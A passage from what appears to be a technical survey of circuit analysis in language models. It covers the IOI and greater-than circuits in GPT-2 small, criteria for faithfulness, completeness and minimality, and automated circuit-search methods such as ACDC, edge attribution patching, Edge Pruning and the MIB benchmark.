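The position signal reaches the second "John" by two routes. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first ("went" in the example), which they find using the record that previous token heads leave there. Induction heads normally help to predict the next word, but in this circuit their output indicates the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from prompts where the first "John" was elsewhere. This did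 at least 88% as much damage as altering the position signal in the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the name but not its position did less than 8% as much.

Finally, the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They repeated the path patching with those three still knocked out and added to the circuit the eight strongest heads that didn't already belong to a class, calling them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two attend mainly to "John".

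| Class | Heads | Attention in the ABBA example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token (2) | 2.2, 4.11 | From "went" to the first "John" | Record which word came before |
| Duplicate token (3) | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is repeated, and where it first occurred |
| Induction (4) | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second "John" to "went" | Provide the same signal by another route |
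| S-inhibition (4) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From "to" to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover (3) | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From "to" to "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover (2) | 10.7, 11.10 | From "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover (8) | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | From "to" to either name | Mostly copy names once the name movers are off |

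The 26 heads act only at certain token positions, which account for 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The MLP blocks stayed on in every test of the circuit, so its complement contains only attention heads.

### Three criteria for a circuit

Write F(C) for the average logit difference when only circuit C is running and its complement is mean-ablated. M is the full model, and C∖K is the circuit after the experimenter has also removed a set of heads K. Wang and colleagues asked for three things:

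- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is a subset K of the other heads for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, which gives the published figure of 87%. A simpler circuit had a gap of only about 0.1. It had 13 heads, because it left out the negative and backup name movers and the three duplicate token and induction heads with the most diffuse attention. If faithfulness were the only criterion, we would choose the simpler circuit and miss the backup heads.

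Completeness is meant to detect this kind of omission. If the experimenter removes the name movers from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model can still do the task using its backup heads, but the circuit fails. This gap in performance shows that the circuit lacks something the model can use. A full test would compare the two after every possible removal, but 26 heads have 2²⁶, or about 67 million, subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled subsets in three ways. They picked heads at random, removed whole classes of heads, and ran a greedy search that added one head at a time to the set of removed heads to make the gap as large as possible.

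The 26-head circuit adds 13 heads to the simpler circuit. It passed the tests that removed random sets or whole classes of heads, whereas the simpler circuit clearly failed. The greedy search then found sets on which both circuits failed about equally badly. For the 26-head circuit, the gap from the model reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of the sets contained four heads: a negative name mover (10.7), an induction head (5.5) and both previous token heads. Each comparison removed the same heads from the circuit and the model, so the gap must have come from heads outside the circuit. But the sets mixed heads from several classes, so Wang and colleagues could not tell what was missing.

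The minimality test also removes heads in groups, because a head with close substitutes may seem useless while the substitutes are working. With the other two duplicate token heads already removed, removing head 0.1 reduced the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60, the largest change for any head. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 tied for the smallest change, from 0.45 to 0.41, with the main and negative name movers already removed. All 26 heads passed, but the test was lenient. It required a change of only 1% of the model's logit difference, and the researchers could choose the most favourable K for each head. Later researchers have proposed stricter definitions and statistical tests.

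### Two meanings of completeness

Many later papers use "completeness" to mean the necessity test, which measures how well the complement performs after the experimenter removes the whole circuit. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) uses the word this way. So do Chen and colleagues, who changed the test because a small sample of subsets K may be a poor guide to all of them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a "completeness" of 0, so a low score is good.

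The two tests are related. If K is the entire circuit, then C∖K is the empty circuit and M∖K is the complement, so Wang and colleagues' formula becomes

|F(empty) − F(complement)|.

The necessity test thus checks one of the 67 million subsets. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but an incomplete circuit can pass it. The simpler IOI circuit, which lacks the backup name movers, probably would. Removing all of its 13 heads also removes the S-inhibition heads, and without them the backup name movers have little information about which name to copy. The model would fail as the test requires, and the test would not reveal that the backup heads were missing from the circuit.

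The original criterion has the opposite problem, because a large gap on a single subset proves that a circuit is incomplete, but small gaps on any practical number of subsets don't prove that it is complete. Hanna and colleagues wanted to show that the circuits found by their search method were complete, but found this hard to test. They would value such a test because many different circuits can be equally faithful, but one that is also complete should be close to unique.

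### A second circuit, built from edges

The IOI circuit was tested head by head, although its description also specifies how the heads connect. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, also tested the connections between components (edges). Their prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. The score is the total probability of the valid two-digit years minus that of the invalid ones, and the intact model scores 81.7%. The counterfactual prompts change the last two digits of the first year to 01, which makes nearly every continuation valid.

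They too worked backwards with path patching. The output depended mainly on MLP blocks 8 to 11 and head 9.1. An MLP block cannot read other positions, so it needs attention heads to bring it the starting year. Further patching found six more heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11) that do this through block 8. In the circuit, the heads identify the starting year, and the later MLP blocks raise the probability of the years above it. Block 8 acts mostly through the later blocks, while block 10 acts mostly on the output directly. Cutting block 8's direct connection to the output reduced performance by 14%, and cutting its connections through the later blocks reduced it by 39%. For block 10, the figures were 56% and 16%.

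The model still scored 72.7%, about 89% of its original performance, when every path outside the circuit carried counterfactual values. When the researchers instead gave counterfactual values to the circuit and left the rest intact, the score was −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones. They also tested other circuits of similar size and position. Those that broke the chain from heads to MLP blocks to output performed very poorly, which suggests that performance depends on the connections as well as the number of components.

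The circuit also explains some of the model's mistakes. When a sentence gives the year something ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and predicts a later year instead of an earlier one.

### What an average can hide

All three of Wang and colleagues' criteria use F, which is an average over prompts, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 7 on one and 1 on the other. The circuit is off by 3 on both prompts, but its faithfulness gap is zero. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found this sort of spread in the real IOI circuit and recommends reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

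Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) made the first systematic attempt to do so in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. For each of three hand-built circuits, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 counterfactual prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model and the circuit on all million pairs. The third circuit completes the documentation of Python functions.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
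|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

These numbers are large. If the model were certain of one word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.6%. But this test was harsher than the original. The usual IOI counterfactual changes only the names in the prompt, while here it could also change the place and object, so the ablated edges carried conflicting information about the whole scene. KL divergence also covers the entire vocabulary, not just the two names. The averages therefore don't contradict the 87%, and the worst cases are more informative.

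For the IOI circuit, the worst cases often involved a romantic object, a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some heads outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences but active in romantic ones. The prompts included only eight objects, so others might also produce bad results. For the Python circuit, seven of the ten worst cases used the same counterfactual prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" even though the original prompt did not contain it. That looks at least partly like spoofing, since the ablation itself introduced the wrong answer. The greater-than circuit performed well, with the same top prediction as the model even in its ten worst cases.

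Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many prompts a worst-case claim requires. A researcher can be 95% sure that the true 99th percentile is no higher than the sample's 99.5th percentile if the sample has at least 1,049 independent prompts.

An average also reveals little about whether a circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 on which the model preferred the wrong name. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model on more than 99% of the prompts. The hand-built circuit came close to always choosing the right name. Its average faithfulness was 0.956 after subtracting the baseline, and it matched the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong.

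The errors that the circuit failed to reproduce depend on heads it leaves out. On a new set of prompts, restoring 63 combinations of a head and a position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75%, while agreement on the correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Restoring random combinations of the same kind raised the share to 41% at most. Many of the restored heads' effects came from the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information these heads received about the object with information from a prompt about a snack, the extended circuit went back to the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. This fits the finding about kisses and necklaces. The object should be irrelevant to who receives it, but it influences the model's choice through heads outside the circuit.

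Wang and colleagues had looked for prompts that would make the mechanism fail. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the model's error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while adding another mention of John did not raise it. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on prompts of this type. The circuit should also have performed poorly, but its logit difference was 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the full model. When Mary was mentioned a third time, the difference was 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the model.

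The ablation caused this result. On ordinary prompts, only the second "John" sends a useful signal to the duplicate token heads, so the circuit includes that connection and the ablation removes those from all other words. On the new prompts, "Mary" is repeated too, but the ablation removes the signal of that repetition, which makes the task easier for the circuit than for the full model. When Nainani and colleagues added ten edges from the second "Mary" to the circuit's original 110, its logit difference fell to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. They did not need to add any heads. The 26 heads seem to describe well which parts the model uses on these prompts, but the original edges apply only to prompts with one repeated name.

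### Different circuits for different prompts

An average over prompts can also combine several mechanisms into one circuit. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that the model got right. Their method uses the stored activations from one ordinary run, without ablating the model. For each head that attends strongly to some word, it splits the attention score into contributions from earlier components, then subtracts the largest contributions until the calculated attention drops below a threshold. The subtracted components join the circuit, and the method repeats the process for any attention heads among them.

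They compared the circuits by their shared edges, counting an edge as shared only if it carried its signal in the same direction of the residual stream in both circuits. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA prompts. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording of the templates.

Name mover 9.9 appears in both GPT-2 groups but receives different input in each. In Franco and colleagues' BABA example, the recipient is the second name, and four heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labelling procedure describes as the second item in a parallel pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to the name that matches. This cannot work for ABBA prompts, where the recipient comes first. The signals there reflect looser cues about parallel or repeated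 structure. Wang and colleagues pooled the two orders, so their single circuit contains the heads that both orders share but does not show that the orders use them differently. This difference may also help explain why the circuit recovers more of the model's performance on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts.

The descriptions of the signals may be unreliable, because a language model wrote and graded them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that predicted them better than chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn that circuits with different edges may perform the same computation, which comparing their structure cannot rule out. A more direct test would be to ablate everything outside the BABA circuit and check whether the model can still name the recipient in ABBA prompts.

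## How do algorithms search for a small sufficient circuit?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit through repeated rounds of path patching, and a new task would need the same work again. Search algorithms automate choosing which edges to keep. Because a graph with 32,491 edges has too many subgraphs to test them all (the count has 9,781 digits), the algorithms remove edges one at a time, estimate every edge's effect from gradients, or train an adjustable switch on each edge.

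### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works from the output back to the input, as a human researcher would. It needs a set of prompts, a counterfactual for each, and a threshold τ.

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompts and store every node's output. Let the circuit H start with all the edges.
2. Begin at the output node. For each edge into it, cut the edge temporarily and run H on the original prompts, with counterfactual values on every edge that is currently cut.
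3. Calculate how much this cut raised the KL divergence between the full model M and the circuit, which is KL(M‖H without the edge) − KL(M‖H). If the rise is below τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Move back to the next node and repeat until no nodes remain.

Each test takes one forward pass (one run of the model over the prompts). Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, the search can skip its incoming edges, since they can no longer affect the output. In Khadka's runs on ten tasks in GPT-2 small, ACDC took between 3,401 and 19,940 forward passes per task. On the greater-than task, Conmy and colleagues' run kept only 68 edges, all of which the earlier manual study had found.

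The threshold τ limits the damage from each cut, but thousands of cuts that each fall slightly below it can add up to a large loss. Setting τ therefore doesn't fix the circuit's size or faithfulness. Researchers usually run the search at several thresholds and compare the results. The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect which ones it keeps. If two edges carry the same information, cutting the first does little damage, so ACDC removes it and then has to keep the second.

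The measure determines which components the search can find. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, ACDC missed the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, ACDC found them only at very small thresholds.

### Estimating every edge from gradients

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) replaced ACDC's separate tests with an approximation that Neel Nanda had proposed. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores all the edges together.

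Take an edge from a sender u to a receiver v. Let z be the sender's output on the original prompt and z′ its output on the counterfactual one. Cutting the edge changes v's input from x to x + (z′ − z). Let L be a loss, such as the logit difference with its sign reversed, and treat it as a function of v's input. A first-order Taylor expansion then gives

L(x + (z′ − z)) − L(x) ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇ᵥL.

The gradient ∇ᵥL gives how fast the loss changes with each entry of v's input. One backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust weights, provides this gradient for every receiver. Two forward passes provide z and z′ for every sender. Three passes per pair of prompts are therefore enough to score every edge in the graph, however many there are. Each edge's final score is its average over many pairs.

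For example, suppose the sender's output is (2, 1) on the original prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the counterfactual, and the gradient at the receiver's input is (−0.8, 0.2). The change is (−1.5, 0.5), so the score is

(−1.5)(−0.8) + (0.5)(0.2) = 1.2 + 0.1 = 1.3.

Cutting the edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.3. For another edge into the same receiver, with a change of (0.1, 0.2), the score is −0.08 + 0.04 = −0.04, so that edge probably doesn't matter.

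The estimate fails when the gradient at the original input doesn't predict the effect of a larger change. Suppose a receiver gets a single number s, and the loss is −4 × min(s, 1), so raising s above 1 has no effect. The original prompt gives s = 2 and the counterfactual gives s = 0, so cutting the edge raises the loss from −4 to 0. But the loss is flat at s = 2, so the gradient and the edge's EAP score are both zero.

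Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, which adapts integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each input word matters to a prediction. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the counterfactual input and the original. With five steps, the points in the example are s = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes are −4, −4, 0, 0 and 0, which average −1.6. Multiplying this average by the change in s, −2, gives a score of 3.2. The true effect is 4, and more steps would bring the estimate closer.

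In a real model, EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and runs the model on each blend. If e and e′ are the original and counterfactual embeddings, the score is

(z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL( e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) ), summed over k = 1 to m.

Hanna and colleagues used m = 5, which in theory makes the method about five times as slow as EAP. The method can also use KL divergence as the loss, which plain EAP can't do because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so every gradient there is zero.

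Both sets of scores are rough. On the Python documentation task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of patching the edges, and overestimated those effects about twofold. EAP still matched the hand-built circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Inaccurate scores can still produce a useful ranking if the important edges come near the top.

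Hanna and colleagues tested faithfulness instead, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on all of them. The gap was widest on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges because EAP had underestimated an edge the task requires, from the input embedding to the first MLP block. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from real patching effects soon exceeded 0.8.

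Other methods, such as relevance patching, replace the gradient. Relevance patching multiplies the change in activation by a relevance signal that starts at the output and passes backwards through the model. Each layer divides the signal among its inputs so that the total stays the same, and the method needs only one backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares relevance patching with EAP-IG and reports an average overlap of only 0.23 between their circuits for the same task when both kept the top 10% of components. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. A circuit can therefore depend more on the scoring method than on the task.

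Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, split a node's activation into a relevant part β, usually its deviation from the mean, and a remainder γ. They then calculate how much of each later activation comes from β alone, without using gradients or patching. When a query and a key multiply, for instance, only the product of their two β parts counts as relevant, and the other three products join the remainder. The method cut the running time from hours to seconds, and its rankings agreed closely with the attention heads in three hand-built circuits.

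### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is to keep the n edges with the largest absolute scores. Using the absolute value keeps edges that lower performance as well as those that raise it. Keeping only the edges with the highest signed scores would produce a circuit that performs better but describes the model less completely.

The top n edges may not form connected routes, and keeping an edge has no effect if it leads to a node with no route to the output. Hanna and colleagues found that a greedy selection gave more faithful circuits. It starts with the output node and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge whose receiver is already in the circuit, so every added edge has a route to the output. A node in the circuit may still have no incoming edges, so it receives only counterfactual values and adds nothing. A final step repeatedly removes such nodes,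 and any without outgoing edges, until none are left. On subject–verb agreement, this step deleted EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits entirely.

Researchers then have to decide when to stop adding edges. They can fix a size and measure faithfulness, or fix a faithfulness and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85% of the model's performance with 1% to 2% of the edges. The two targets can rank methods differently, as this invented example shows:

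| Method | Faithfulness at 200 edges | Edges needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1,000 |
| B | 0.70 | 500 |

The better search method can depend on whether the target is a size, such as 200 edges, or a level of faithfulness, such as 0.9. Ranking the edges makes it easy to build a circuit of any size, but finding the smallest faithful one requires testing several sizes. Faithfulness can also fall as edges are added, so a circuit that just reaches the target may drop below it at the next size.

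### Learning which edges to keep

Scoring edges separately ignores how they interact. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, optimise all the edges together. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge a mask m between 0 and 1, which mixes its original and counterfactual signals:

signal on the edge = m·z + (1 − m)·z′.

This is the formula for running a circuit, except that the switch can now take values between on and off. Gradient descent can adjust such a switch gradually, whereas a strict choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. During training, the method samples each mask as

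s = σ( (2/3)·log(u / (1 − u)) + a )

m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1; u is a random number between 0 and 1; and a is the quantity that training adjusts. The second line stretches s slightly and clips it, so masks can reach exactly 0 or 1. For example, when u = 0.5, the mask is 1 if a = 3, 0.5 if a = 0, and 0 if a = −3.

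The loss has a fidelity term and a sparsity term:

loss = KL(M‖circuit) + λ₁(t − r) + λ₂(t − r)²,

where r is the share of edges removed and t is the target share. The target rises from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. Gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ at the same time, so the penalty grows while r remains below the target. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each node a mask that multiplies the masks of its outgoing edges, because training with edge masks alone had trouble removing enough edges. At the end, they choose a cutoff and round every mask to 0 or 1. Moving the cutoff gives a circuit of any desired size.

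The method needs more memory than EAP. Each receiver has its own mixture of signals, so the model has to store every earlier output separately.

DiscoGP learns masks too, but it can mask individual weights as well as edges, and it replaces whatever it removes with zeros. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (since retitled *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*), sample a score s for each mask and round it immediately:

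s = σ( (l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / T )

m = 1 if s > 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

Here l is learned, U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the temperature T controls how close s tends to be to 0 or 1. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the backward pass treats m as if it were s. This straight-through estimator lets the model run with strict on-off switches while training still adjusts l.

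*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), which applies DiscoGP to speech models, gives the full objective as

loss = L(fidelity) + λ_c·L(completeness) + λ_s·L(sparsity).

The fidelity term is the negative log-probability that the circuit gives to the full model's chosen answer. Yu and colleagues prefer this to KL divergence over the whole vocabulary because a circuit for one task need not reproduce the model's other behaviour. The sparsity term is the share of weights and edges that remain. The completeness term is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the possible answers and the complement's predictions, which is lowest when the complement gives every answer equal probability.

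DiscoGP includes the necessity test in the search, and its completeness term penalises a circuit that leaves out a second route that can perform the task. But the search can also satisfy this term by including general-purpose components in the circuit, because the rest of the model would fail at almost any task without them.

Chen, Jin and colleagues judge that optimisation methods tend to outperform the alternatives, and describe DiscoGP's reported results as the best.

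### Accuracy, size and running time

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on an IOI dataset with 30 templates. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges in GPT-2 small. They then measured the KL divergence of the remaining circuit's output from the full model's, where lower is better. They ran all three methods on one Nvidia H100 GPU.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
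|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

A circuit that chose at random between the two names would score about 0.69, and only Edge Pruning's circuits did better. EAP was by far the fastest on small datasets. Edge Pruning runs a fixed number of training steps, so it takes about the same time on any dataset, and it was the fastest with 100,000 examples. One of its circuits, with 1.2% of the edges, was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. The methods' results differed less on simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single template. The comparison did not include EAP-IG.

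Khadka compared the methods differently, setting a faithfulness target of 0.9 on a scale based on KL divergence. The third method, MechRL, uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to train a policy that prunes the graph. Each entry gives the number of edges kept, with the faithfulness in brackets where it was below 0.9.

| Task in GPT-2 small | ACDC | EAP-IG, greedy selection | MechRL |
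|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Country–capital | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC looks much better in Khadka's test than in Bhaskar and colleagues' test. Khadka used only 20 pairs of prompts per task, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues used many more templates and tested the circuits on unseen prompts. A small circuit may be enough for a narrow set of sentences but not for a varied one. EAP-IG found small circuits for tasks that depend on a few strong connections, such as greater-than, but needed thousands of edges when the effect was spread across more connections.

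MechRL does not search the whole graph. EAP-IG first selects 3,000 candidate edges, and at each step the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all of one component's outgoing edges, or stop. One forward pass then measures the new faithfulness f. The reward is the change in

Φ = w(1 − k/3,000) − λ·max(0, τ − f),

where k is the number of edges left and τ is now the target faithfulness. The first term rewards removing edges. The second applies only when faithfulness is below the target, and λ is large enough to make missing the target costly.

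The policy learned more than EAP-IG's ranking. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in its circuits had scores too low to be included in a top-n circuit of the same size, and deleting these edges reduced faithfulness on nine of ten tasks. Using the trained policy takes about 2,500 forward passes per task, fewer than ACDC uses. But training it took about 600,000, and adapting it to a new task takes roughly 40,000 more. Khadka concludes that a search procedure can transfer between tasks, but does not claim that this one is the best way to find a small circuit.

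ACDC takes too much compute to run on larger models. To show that Edge Pruning could scale, Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code that has 3.87 million edges. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". When the prompt included three worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25% accuracy, compared with 89.25% for the full model. With instructions instead of examples, a circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79.25%, compared with 82%. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100s. Both circuits contain less than 0.04% of the model's edges, but even a thousand edges are hard to interpret, and the researchers explained only a small part of one circuit.

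Several later studies ran their searches on smaller models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the main 2025 benchmark goes up to 8 billion. Research on larger models often selects different units. For example, the study of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct described earlier selected individual neurons rather than edges.

### A circuit for one prompt

All these searches normally average scores over many prompts that share a task. *Query Circuits* looks for the edges that produce the answer to one particular question, which may not belong to a well-defined task. Scores from a single prompt are noisier than these averages. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits for individual IOI prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, compared with about 65% for one circuit built from the whole dataset.

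The solution is to try several edge rankings. For most tasks, the researchers produced nine paraphrases of the question and used EAP-IG to score the edges on the original and each paraphrase. They built a circuit of the same size from each set of scores, tested all ten circuits on the original question, and kept the most faithful one.

Ordinary faithfulness was too unstable for this purpose. On one question, the model's score was −0.04 on the original and −0.16 on the counterfactual, so the denominator was only 0.12. A circuit that scored 0.10 then had a faithfulness of about 2.15. *Query Circuits* therefore uses a bounded measure:

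1 − min( |m(full) − m(C)| / |m(full) − m(empty)|, 1 ).

It penalises circuits equally for doing better or worse than the model, and gives this circuit a score of 0.

On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored about 0.6 on average. Without the paraphrases, EAP-IG needed 51.7% of the edges to reach that level. Some of the improvement may be luck, because the method picks the best of ten circuits on the same question used for the final score. In one IOI example, though, 66 edges appeared in all ten 500-edge circuits and in the circuit for the whole dataset, which suggests the circuits share a common core.

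### Scoring a method across circuit sizes

In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) try to compare search methods without depending on one threshold or circuit size. They use four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. They test GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion), Llama-3.1 (8 billion) and a model they trained to contain a known circuit. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual, and a private test set determines the rankings on a public leaderboard.

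Each method supplies circuits at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. Plotting faithfulness f against the share of edges k gives a curve, from which the benchmark calculates two scores:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, both from k = 0 to 1.

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Methods score higher when they find edges that help performance, and scores can exceed 1. The circuit–model distance (CMD), used earlier to compare path and edge patching, is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so 0 is the best score.

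Brunello and colleagues published these leaderboard results in November 2025. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.28, 0.72 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Patching every edge | 2.30, 0.02 | 1.21, 0.49 | 0.85, 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (blending activations) | 1.82, 0.03 | 1.63, 0.01 | 0.77, 0.05 |
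| UGS (learned masks) | 0.97, 0.03 | 0.98, 0.03 | 1.17, 0.20 |

The CPR and CMD in one cell must come from different circuits, since circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.30 could not also be within 0.02 of the model. No method leads in every column. EAP-IG has the best CMD on both Qwen tasks, ahead of the patching effects that it approximates, so exact scores for individual edges evidently don't guarantee a good set of edges. Mueller and colleagues likewise found that attribution and learned masks did best overall. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports that combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects.

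These scores depend little on how well very small circuits perform. The benchmark approximates the areas by joining the ten points with straight lines, so wide gaps between sizes count for more. The circuits with 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges get 85% of the weight, while those with 1% or less get about 1.4% in total. If a method's circuits failed completely up to 1% and matched the model perfectly at every larger size, its CMD would be about 0.014, roughly equal to the best score in the table. A researcher who wants a circuit small enough to interpret should look at the left end of the curve rather than the total.

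### What a planted circuit can test

A faithful circuit may not be the one the model normally uses, so researchers also test search methods on models whose circuit they know in advance. Some of these models, such as the small transformer described earlier that calculates the proportion of x's, have weights compiled from a program. The benchmark's extra model was instead trained to implement a chosen IOI circuit. Researchers can then count how many correct edges a method finds and how many wrong ones it includes.

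For a method that ranks edges, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Hsu and colleagues' method averaged 0.97 for attention heads, but this was measured against hand-built circuits in trained models, which are a weaker standard. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and omit important ones, so a method could lose points for correctly disagreeing with them.

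Recovering a planted circuit shows that the code works and that the search can separate relevant from irrelevant edges when the answer is clear. Edge Pruning recovered the circuits of two compiled programs perfectly. But the compiled models have only two or three layers and lack the backup heads and shared components that complicate the search in GPT-2 small. Bhaskar and colleagues also had to adjust the settings for each program, increasing the number of training steps to 6,000 for the one that reverses a list, compared with 720 for the other. Choosing good settings is easier when the correct circuit is known, which it isn't for a trained language model.

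The opposite test is to search a model that should contain no circuit for the task. Conmy and colleagues did this by resetting the weights of trained networks. ACDC and the two pruning methods they had adapted all produced circuits with a much higher KL divergence than in the trained networks, as they should. But the pruning methods could still reduce the divergence in the reset networks, especially with zero ablation, which suggests that they are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

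## What does it mean for a circuit to be minimal?

All the search methods described so far try to keep circuits small, and researchers often call the results minimal, a word that can mean several things. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) study a transformer that finds equations to fit numerical data. They call a circuit minimal if removing any one of its components leaves its performance at least a set amount below the full model's. A circuit can meet this definition and still be three times as large as necessary.

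### Four definitions

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimality. Each depends on a pass/fail test of sufficiency, such as whether the KL divergence is below some threshold. For example, suppose three components contribute +2, +3 and −3 to a model's output, so the output is 2. Ablating a component sets its contribution to zero, and a circuit passes if its output is within 0.5 of 2.

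| Components kept | Output | Sufficient? |
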